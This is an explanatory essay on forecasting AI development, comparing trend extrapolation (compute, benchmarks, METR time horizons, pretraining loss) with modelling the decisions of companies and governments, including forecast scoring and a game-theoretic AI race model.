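# Modeling decision-makers versus extrapolating trends when forecasting AI development

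## What does it mean to forecast AI from trends or from decision-makers?

AI forecasting means predicting how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and what companies and governments will do about them. Officials use these forecasts to plan laws, companies use them to plan investment, and safety researchers use them to choose problems, since work that takes twenty years to produce results is of little use if powerful AI arrives in five. Some forecasters take a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power developers use, and extend the trend. Others study the people whose decisions affect that growth, such as the executives who order chips, the investors who supply the money, and the officials who could ban AI development.

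### The largest training run of 2029

Both kinds of forecaster can estimate how much compute the largest training run of 2029 will use. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model from a large amount of data.

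A forecaster who extrapolates the trend needs a starting point and a growth rate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI development, supplies both. The largest training run it lists is for xAI's model Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute behind the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Four more years of fivefold growth would multiply Grok 4's compute by 625, to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in mid-2029. Fourfold growth would give 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP and sixfold growth 6.5 × 10^29. That range is too narrow, because it reflects only uncertainty about past growth and leaves out the chance that the growth rate changes.

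The forecast also depends on the starting point. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Growing fivefold a year from there, training compute would reach only about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2029. The trend line through Grok 4 predicts a record of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP for mid-2026. So either another developer has trained a larger model without publishing its compute, or the two counts measure different things, or growth has already slowed slightly.

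An actor-centred forecaster starts by asking who will pay for a training run, what they expect in return, and who could stop them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page (November 2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The expected return is revenue, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

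That same analysis gives a reason to doubt that the trend will continue. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for now they can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of it. Once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling twice would bring it to $4 trillion in 2029, about 12% of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically, and investors would have to expect that faster growth before the money was spent.

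Suppose the squeeze comes in mid-2027 and training runs then grow only as fast as the computing power of newly sold chips, which increases 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest run of mid-2029 would use about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, a quarter of the trend forecast. But the squeeze might not limit the largest runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, a leading training run occupies only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it runs. A company determined to stay on trend could give one run a larger share of its chips and serve its customers with fewer, so the forecast depends partly on what the company would choose.

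*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counted 41 local ballot contests on data center development in the United States on 3 November 2026. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them, and five of the measures they passed were outright bans. A developer can often build in another county, so these votes probably raise costs and delay construction more than they cap the total. A national law could cap the total, because developers could not avoid it by moving to another county.

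### Methods and questions

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting its past growth and extending it. Epoch AI recommends it as the baseline, which involves examining how the quantity has grown recently, investigating why, and assuming the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it won't. Actor-centred forecasting works from the aims, beliefs, powers and constraints of the people or bodies that make the decisions, using informal reasoning, role-play or a formal model of bargaining. When the question is about a quantity, actor-centred forecasting can contribute most by warning of a trend break, which is a lasting change in a trend's growth rate.

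Either method can be used to forecast a quantity, such as the compute in a training run or a company's revenue, or a decision, such as whether Congress will require a licence for large training runs or whether a company will publish its model. Extrapolation is a more natural fit for quantities and actor-centred reasoning for decisions, but the actor-centred forecaster above arrived at a number of FLOP, and later examples use past frequencies to forecast a decision.

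Many forecasting questions depend on both trends and decisions. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from a Brussels think tank, is based on nine yes-or-no variables. One is whether the public can download a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, which requires both that training compute pass that threshold and that a developer choose to release the model. GPT-6 Astra is already close to 10^27 FLOP, so a forecaster who looked only at compute would miss most of the remaining uncertainty, which is about the developer's choice.

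### From compute to AI timelines

Compute is popular with forecasters because they can measure it and it has grown regularly. It is only the first step towards predicting what AI will be able to do, which is what most people want to know.

Another trend is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same performance out of less calculation. Forecasters often multiply compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. If developers use five times the compute and their algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows tenfold. Forecasters also track ability using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on that index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models and by 14 points a year once developers began,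 in September 2024, to release models that reason at length before answering. This upward break in the trend may not be the last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizons are useful because the scale has no ceiling, whereas a benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything on it correctly.

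The last step in the chain is the AI timeline, a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach some stated ability. *Forecasting*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, summarises the best-known early example, the 2020 "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. She put the probability of AI that transforms the economy and society by 2055 at about 50%. Two years later she moved the 50% date to around 2040.

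The last step of such a chain is the weakest. Epoch AI is confident in compute trends but says they can't be used to predict when AI will reach general intelligence, meaning the ability to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, and benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI.

### Why each method needs the other

Compute grows because particular people sign contracts for chips, power and buildings, and anyone who extrapolates the trend assumes that they will keep choosing as before. Epoch AI states this condition when it says compute can stay on trend until 2030 "as long as investment keeps growing". Its earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, analyzed electric power and other physical limits but left a thorough analysis of investment decisions outside its scope. When Epoch AI projected how many large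 models developers would release by 2030, it produced cautious and aggressive versions partly by varying the assumed investment in the largest training run.

Cotra's timeline contains the same kind of assumption. She assumed that developers' willingness to spend would double every two years after 2025 and level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, a ceiling she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. This parameter is a forecast of human decisions. It already matters for near-term forecasts, because Epoch AI projects that the computing clusters behind the leading models of 2030 will cost $200 billion, which is close to 1% of US GDP.

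One decision can disturb a trend more when fewer people are deciding. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Only a handful of developers train the largest models. One of them, OpenAI, trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's decision not to take the time for a larger run while under strong market pressure. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so a forecaster tracking only that budget would have missed the drop in compute for the final training run.

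Predicting what a company or government will do also requires some idea of the circumstances it will face, and for AI that means projecting a trend. When CFG's scenario builders removed implausible combinations of their nine variables, they discarded every future in which the United States and China race for strategic advantage through AI before AI has greatly accelerated AI research. They judged that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without that acceleration. They may be wrong, since governments have raced for less, but their prediction about governments depends on how capable AI has become.

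### How to score a forecast

Comparing the methods requires a way to keep score. For yes-or-no questions forecasters mostly use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

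Lower Brier scores are better. Averaged over many questions, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score, so scores from different tournaments are not always comparable. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q and announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

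A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for her other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose the next 41 local votes on data centres split as the last ones did, and a forecaster gives every one of them 98%. She is almost perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier score of 0.024 looks excellent. But she can't tell which town will break the pattern, as Harwood, North Dakota, did in 2026.

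She has used only the base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases. A low score may just mean that the questions were easy, so a fair test compares each forecaster with someone who knows only the base rate. A forecaster's skill is the share of that person's error that he removes, which would be a quarter for a rival who scored 0.018 on those 41 votes.

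Another minimum standard is the no-change forecast, which predicts that things will stay as they are. It is hard to beat for decisions, since in most months most governments do not pass the law or sign the treaty in question, but it does very badly for a quantity that quintuples every year. If the largest run of 2029 does come in at 8 × 10^28 FLOP, the trend forecast of 3 × 10^29 will have missed by a factor of four, while a forecast that the record would stay at Grok 4's level will have missed by a factor of about 160. (Forecasters measure such errors as ratios, so guessing half the true value counts the same as guessing double.) An actor-centred forecast of compute therefore has to beat the trend itself, which it can do only by correctly predicting a break. A forecaster who predicts breaks that never come will do worse than one who simply extends the trend.

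CFG's scenarios can't be scored for accuracy, because CFG describes them as "not predictive" and attaches no probabilities to them. That is a legitimate choice for a planning tool. AI timelines do carry probabilities, but for a single event that may be decades away, so forecasters mostly have to judge them by intermediate questions that resolve sooner.

### Inside view and outside view

Readers often confuse the contrast between trends and actors with an older one that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues drew between the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case at hand, such as a company's plans and obstacles. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and asking how similar cases turned out. Extrapolation looks like the outside view, and thinking about what a chief executive wants looks like the inside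 view.

Trend extrapolation and decision-maker modeling can each take an outside or an inside view. Extending the compute trend unchanged is an outside view. Epoch AI also takes an inside view, which still extrapolates but examines the trend's components. The time that leading models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year. There are economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months, a limit developers would reach around 2027 at the current growth rate. Longer runs have supplied about a third of past scaling, so growth could slow after that unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

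Forecasters can also predict what decision-makers will do from how similar decisions have turned out, without a theory of what those people want. To predict whether voters in an Ohio county will approve a data centre ban, a forecaster could interview them, or she could start from the fact that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 contests. Similarly, counting how often governments have restricted a profitable technology within a few years of the first public alarm would give a starting probability for AI regulation.

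Choosing comparable cases is the hard part. Ballot contests take place only where somebody cared enough to force a vote, so 40 out of 41 is weak evidence about counties that never held one and weaker evidence about Congress. *Forecasting* suggests averaging three to five cases from different fields, and offers nuclear technology's passage from peaceful to military use and the spread of the gene-editing tool CRISPR as comparisons for how fast AI might become dangerous. CFG doubts that history helps much, because AI is moving so fast and its politics are so unsettled. Both have a point. A forecaster who picks nuclear weapons as the comparison will start from a very different probability of government action than one who picks social media, and the choice relies on the inside view because it depends on what each believes about AI in particular.

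## How are compute and benchmark trends extrapolated?

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks a measure, transforms it so that growth looks like a straight line, picks a stretch of history, fits the line, extends it and puts an error range around the result. Picking the stretch of history means deciding which earlier years resemble the ones ahead, so extrapolators have to choose comparable cases too. A spreadsheet can fit and extend the line in seconds, but the other steps take judgement, and two careful people working from the same data can produce forecasts that are years apart.

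### Turning growth into a straight line

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year follows

x(t) = x₀ · e^(μt),

where x₀ is its value at the start, t is the time in years and μ is the growth rate. Taking natural logarithms gives ln x(t) = ln x₀ + μt, which is a straight line with slope μ. Training compute that grows fivefold a year has μ = ln 5, or about 1.61. Its doubling time is ln 2 divided by μ, or 0.43 years, a little over five months. Most forecasters fit the line by least squares: they choose the slope and starting height that make the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the data as small as possible.

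Benchmark scores need a different transformation because they can't rise above 100%. Suppose the best score on a benchmark went from 10% to 20% in a year. A straight line through the percentages reaches 100% eight years later and 110% the next year. Forecasters avoid this by extrapolating the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In log-odds, a rise from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81. A rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, although it is only a fifth as large in percentage points. Adding 0.81 a year to the log-odds of 20% gives scores of 36%, 56%, 74% and 86% over the next four years, an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

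Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, also gives a reason to use log-odds. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies it to AI models on mathematics questions. The log-odds that model i answers question j correctly are a_j(θ_i − b_j), where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises steadily, so do the log-odds on any one question. A whole benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its total score follows a logistic curve only roughly.

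Some scores need correcting first. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25%, and a benchmark with errors in its answer key may have a true ceiling of 95%. Epoch AI corrects one benchmark for both effects by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. With these figures, a raw 60% would become 50%. Even after this correction, log-odds are unreliable near the top of the scale. On a 100-question test, answering one more question correctly to go from 98 to 99 raises the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as doubling a score from 2% to 4%.

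Composite measures such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index stay useful longer because forecasters can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on older ones. According to Epoch AI, the record on that index rose from 144.6 in March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 158.6 in March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro), or about 15 points a year. Extending that trend by eight months gives roughly 169 for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was about four months ahead of the trend.

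### The error range

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived an error range for the cost of technologies. The same mathematics works for other quantities that grow roughly exponentially. They treat the logarithm of the quantity, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Each year the logarithm changes by the average growth μ plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. Someone who fits a line by least squares expects the point after a bad year to be back on the line. In a random walk the shock lasts, so the forecaster starts from the latest observation and adds μ for each year ahead. For the largest training run of 2029, this favours the forecast of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP that starts from GPT-6 Astra over the forecast of 3 × 10^29 that starts from Grok 4, provided the two compute counts measure the same thing.

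The forecaster estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes. Measured in units of the estimated K², the expected squared error h years ahead is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m).

The h term comes from future shocks adding up, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly. The h²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more with each year ahead and shrinks as the history gets longer. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K from few data points, and is close to 1 when m is large.

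A forecast four years ahead from Grok 4, based on five yearly changes, has h = 4 and m = 5, so h + h²/m is 4 + 16/5 = 7.2. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure, about a third up or down), the 90% range runs from about 6 × 10^28 to 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP. This range is far wider than the one based on past growth alone, and it includes the 8 × 10^28 FLOP that would follow from a spending squeeze in 2027.

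The true range may be wider still. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. The logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, with shocks of 0.24, and that of DNA sequencing cost fell by 0.84, with shocks of 0.83. The logarithm of training compute grows by 1.61 a year, but the comparison is loose because compute depends on spending as well as cost. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tend to follow good years. With a moderate carry-over from one year's shock to the next (0.5 on their scale), the 7.2 in the example becomes 11. They did not model trend breaks, but their 53 technologies included several, which they judged too small and too rare to make forecasting hopeless.

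### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known trend in AI ability. Its method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. In symbols,

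log-odds of success = β(ln H − ln T),

where T is the human time for the task and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When T equals H the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the log-odds equal ln 4. If β is 1, that is a quarter of H, so an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

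A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent may finish them in far less time. Its chances of success can also be far from even on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they suit a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project.

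METR's estimate of the growth rate is more trustworthy than its estimates of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. If METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, though, the error would grow with task length and distort the slope too. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without data that METR has not published.

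METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon would grow quickly in that range even if its underlying ability were rising at the usual pace.

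METR's measurements are also weak for long tasks, because it has few of them. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the results useful.

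### Which years to fit

METR originally estimated, from models released between 2019 and early 2025, that AI agents' time horizons doubled every seven months. Newsroom America gives the recent pace as a doubling every four months. At the faster rate, an agent with a 4-hour horizon today would reach 256 hours in 24 months, and at the slower rate it would reach about 43 hours. Both forecasts extend a real trend, but they differ by a factor of six because one uses data going back to 2019 and the other uses only the recent pace.

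In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post from early 2026, a METR researcher called their forecasts for the year much too conservative within about a month of making them. The longest time horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

A longer history gives more data, which shrinks the h²/m term, but some of that data may describe a process that has ended. Epoch AI tested which of eight curves would have forecast best by fitting each to the early part of a series, measuring its error over the next six months, then adding one observation and repeating. On three of four measures, including METR's horizons and Epoch's own Capabilities Index, two straight lines forecast best, with the steeper one for reasoning models. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, a LessWrong post,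 similarly found that two slopes beat both a single line and a smooth curve on the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not been training models for. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The fast recent trend is therefore probably the right one to extrapolate for software tasks, but there is much less evidence that it applies to legal advice or management.

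### Is growth faster than exponential?

METR fits a plain exponential to time horizons. For models up to March 2025, this fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Fitting only the left half of an S would also leave the ceiling almost undetermined, since tiny changes in the data could move it by a large amount.

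The later speed-up could be fitted with two straight lines or with a hyperbolic curve. Two straight lines imply one jump to a faster rate, which then holds. A hyperbolic curve implies that each doubling comes sooner than the one before, until the forecast becomes infinite on a particular date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. A 4-hour horizon would then reach roughly 1,700 hours in 24 months, compared with 256 hours if every doubling took four months. An infinite horizon is impossible if it means infinite ability, but it could mean that AI can complete any task a person could, however long.

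Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate because, on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also forecast well. I expect the data to stay ambiguous for a while, because the curves differ greatly over three years but only slightly over six months. The case for acceleration therefore rests mainly on the idea that AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. The AI Futures Model is an attempt to quantify this feedback.

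### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers measure success by the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the fourth is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69. The reported loss is the average over a large text.

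In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a shared yardstick for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

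The exact ratio is uncertain because few models came out after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on the fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports two doubts about the data. The code sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss even if the model stays the same. Mowshowitz still thinks the break is real, and the token change came well before 2026.

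Techkoll reports that measures of ability show no matching break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. The history of reasoning models supports this. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on that stage. A forecaster would have needed both measures to catch the 2024 break, which appeared only in benchmarks, and the 2026 break, which appeared only in the loss.

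*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the new break came from OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, by combining accumulated research with computing power it already had. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That is what one would expect if much of OpenAI's jump was catching up. Alternatively, AI itself may now be speeding up pretraining research, and Pachocki expects it to contribute to a burst of advances as early as 2027. If gw is right, the slope should ease once OpenAI has used its accumulated research, whereas AI-driven research would keep it steep.

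### Thresholds, causes and dates

Forecasters must choose a threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) before they can use a trend in time horizons or compute to predict its date. The table starts from a 16-hour time horizon, the longest METR could measure reliably in May 2026, and shows how many months it would take to reach each of three candidate thresholds.

| Threshold for the 50% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
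|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 41 months | 72 months |

Moving the threshold from a month to ten years delays the forecast date by more than two years, even on the fast trend. The problem is worse for pretraining loss, because its units mean nothing to a layperson. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

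Benchmark thresholds may also fail to carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, real work would lag the chart by about 20 months on the four-month doubling trend. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the lag. He also addresses the objection that his data leave out Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead.

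How long growth lasts depends on its cause. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, observes that compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year before 2024. Horizons then began growing about tenfold a year while compute kept to its old pace, so something other than total compute caused the speedup. The post suggests that developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't do for long before it takes up much of their computing budget. Its best guess was a return to seven-month doublings by 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, equal to two extra years of progress at the old rate. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives the same explanation but estimates the one-time gain at less than a year of progress. METR's November finding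 that growth was still exponential rules out a stall but not a return to the slower doubling, which would also be exponential.

Company-level data support the idea of a one-time gain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, separates the Capabilities Index by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice. The industry record is the best score from any developer, so if a second company makes the same change a year later and takes the lead, the whole field can seem to accelerate again.

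Trend breaks are also hard to date, even afterwards. METR mentioned in its first report, in March 2025, that growth might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this, and confirmation came in early 2026. The trend in OpenAI's loss broke in February 2026, but outsiders didn't learn of it until November, when the company chose to publish. But if gw is right, people who followed OpenAI knew from public evidence that it had fallen behind on pretraining and had every reason to fix the problem, so they could have expected a jump, though they couldn't have predicted its size.

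## How can one forecast what companies and governments will decide?

Anyone who expected OpenAI to catch up on pretraining was making an informal actor-centred forecast. Most organisations also predict others' decisions informally. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) cites a survey of 59 forecasting practitioners, 85% of whom said their organisations' methods for predicting competitors' actions included expert opinion, while 8% reported using formal game theory and 7% role-playing.

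In more formal methods, the forecaster either writes down her assumptions or has other people role-play the dispute. To illustrate the difference, suppose the US Congress is considering whether to require developers to get a licence for very large AI training runs.

### Role thinking

Role thinking means imagining yourself in another party's position and predicting what you would do. The forecaster lists the parties to the dispute and writes down what each wants, believes and can do. She then works out what each would choose, given what she expects the others to do. The result is one person's prediction, perhaps with a probability.

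A forecaster who imagines herself in a decision-maker's role can usually build a good case for several answers. The head of a leading AI company might oppose a licensing requirement because waiting for a licence would delay the next product, or support it because smaller rivals would struggle to get one. Role thinking gives her no way to weigh these motives against each other.

A forecaster who imagines a decision-maker's position is still outside the role, and holding a role changes how people read evidence. Green describes an experiment in which researchers told half the participants that they would represent the complainant in a legal dispute and the other half that they would represent the defendant. All of them then read the same material and estimated a fair judgement, and the two groups' estimates diverged. Green and Armstrong (2011) found in *Role Thinking* that role thinking did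 not improve accuracy, and concluded that thinking hard about a conflict is not enough.

### Structured analogies

Structured analogies is a procedure for forecasting from comparable cases. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the dispute and a list of possible outcomes, then recruits experts who know similar disputes. Each expert lists past cases, rates how similar each one is to the present dispute, and notes which listed outcome it matches. The administrator then calculates the forecast, usually from the outcome of each expert's most similar case. Having the administrator do this keeps experts from listing sensible cases and then disregarding what those cases imply.

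Suppose an expert on the licence question lists three cases and rates them out of ten:

- Civilian nuclear power, rated 7. Private companies may run reactors only with a federal licence.
- Social media, rated 6. Congress has never required a licence.
- Genetic engineering in the 1970s, rated 5. The National Institutes of Health set safety rules for research with federal funding, but Congress did not require a licence.

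The most similar case suggests a licence, but weighting all three cases by similarity gives a licence a probability of only 39% (7/18). If the administrator counts the genetic engineering rules as a licence, that rises to 67% (12/18). The forecast therefore depends on how the administrator combines and classifies the cases, and on which cases the expert remembered. People remember dramatic cases more easily than the many technologies that governments never regulated. In the tests reported in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), experts using structured analogies still did better than chance.

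### Game theory and the race to build AI

A game theorist lists the players, what each one knows and can do, and how much each values every possible outcome. She then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. She predicts that the players will make those choices.

The best-known example for AI is the race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). (Green's co-author is a different Armstrong, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong.) In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

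A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team wins, as long as it wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which equals es. Against that, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now less safe by δ. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so

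s = μ/(ne),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster.

If every team's capability is public, the runner-up will cut its safety to overtake the leader, but no lower than (1 − e) times the leader's safety level, where e is the enmity between teams. Below that, it would rather lose. The leader stays ahead by setting its own safety level to s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability (or s = 1 if the lead is larger than e). At full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level therefore equals its lead. The table shows the average chance of disaster when μ = 1.

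| Teams | e = 0.5, capabilities unknown | e = 0.5, capabilities public | e = 1, capabilities unknown | e = 1, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 61% | 75% | 80% |

The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also grows when teams know more about where they stand, which *Racing to the precipice* calls a surprising result. A team that knows it is barely ahead, or barely behind, has the strongest reason to cut corners. A larger μ, which makes skill count for more than risk-taking, reduces the danger. EA Forum's *AI race* page points out that the model fits not only AI but any technology whose first developer takes most of the benefit and whose developers can speed up by relaxing safety precautions.

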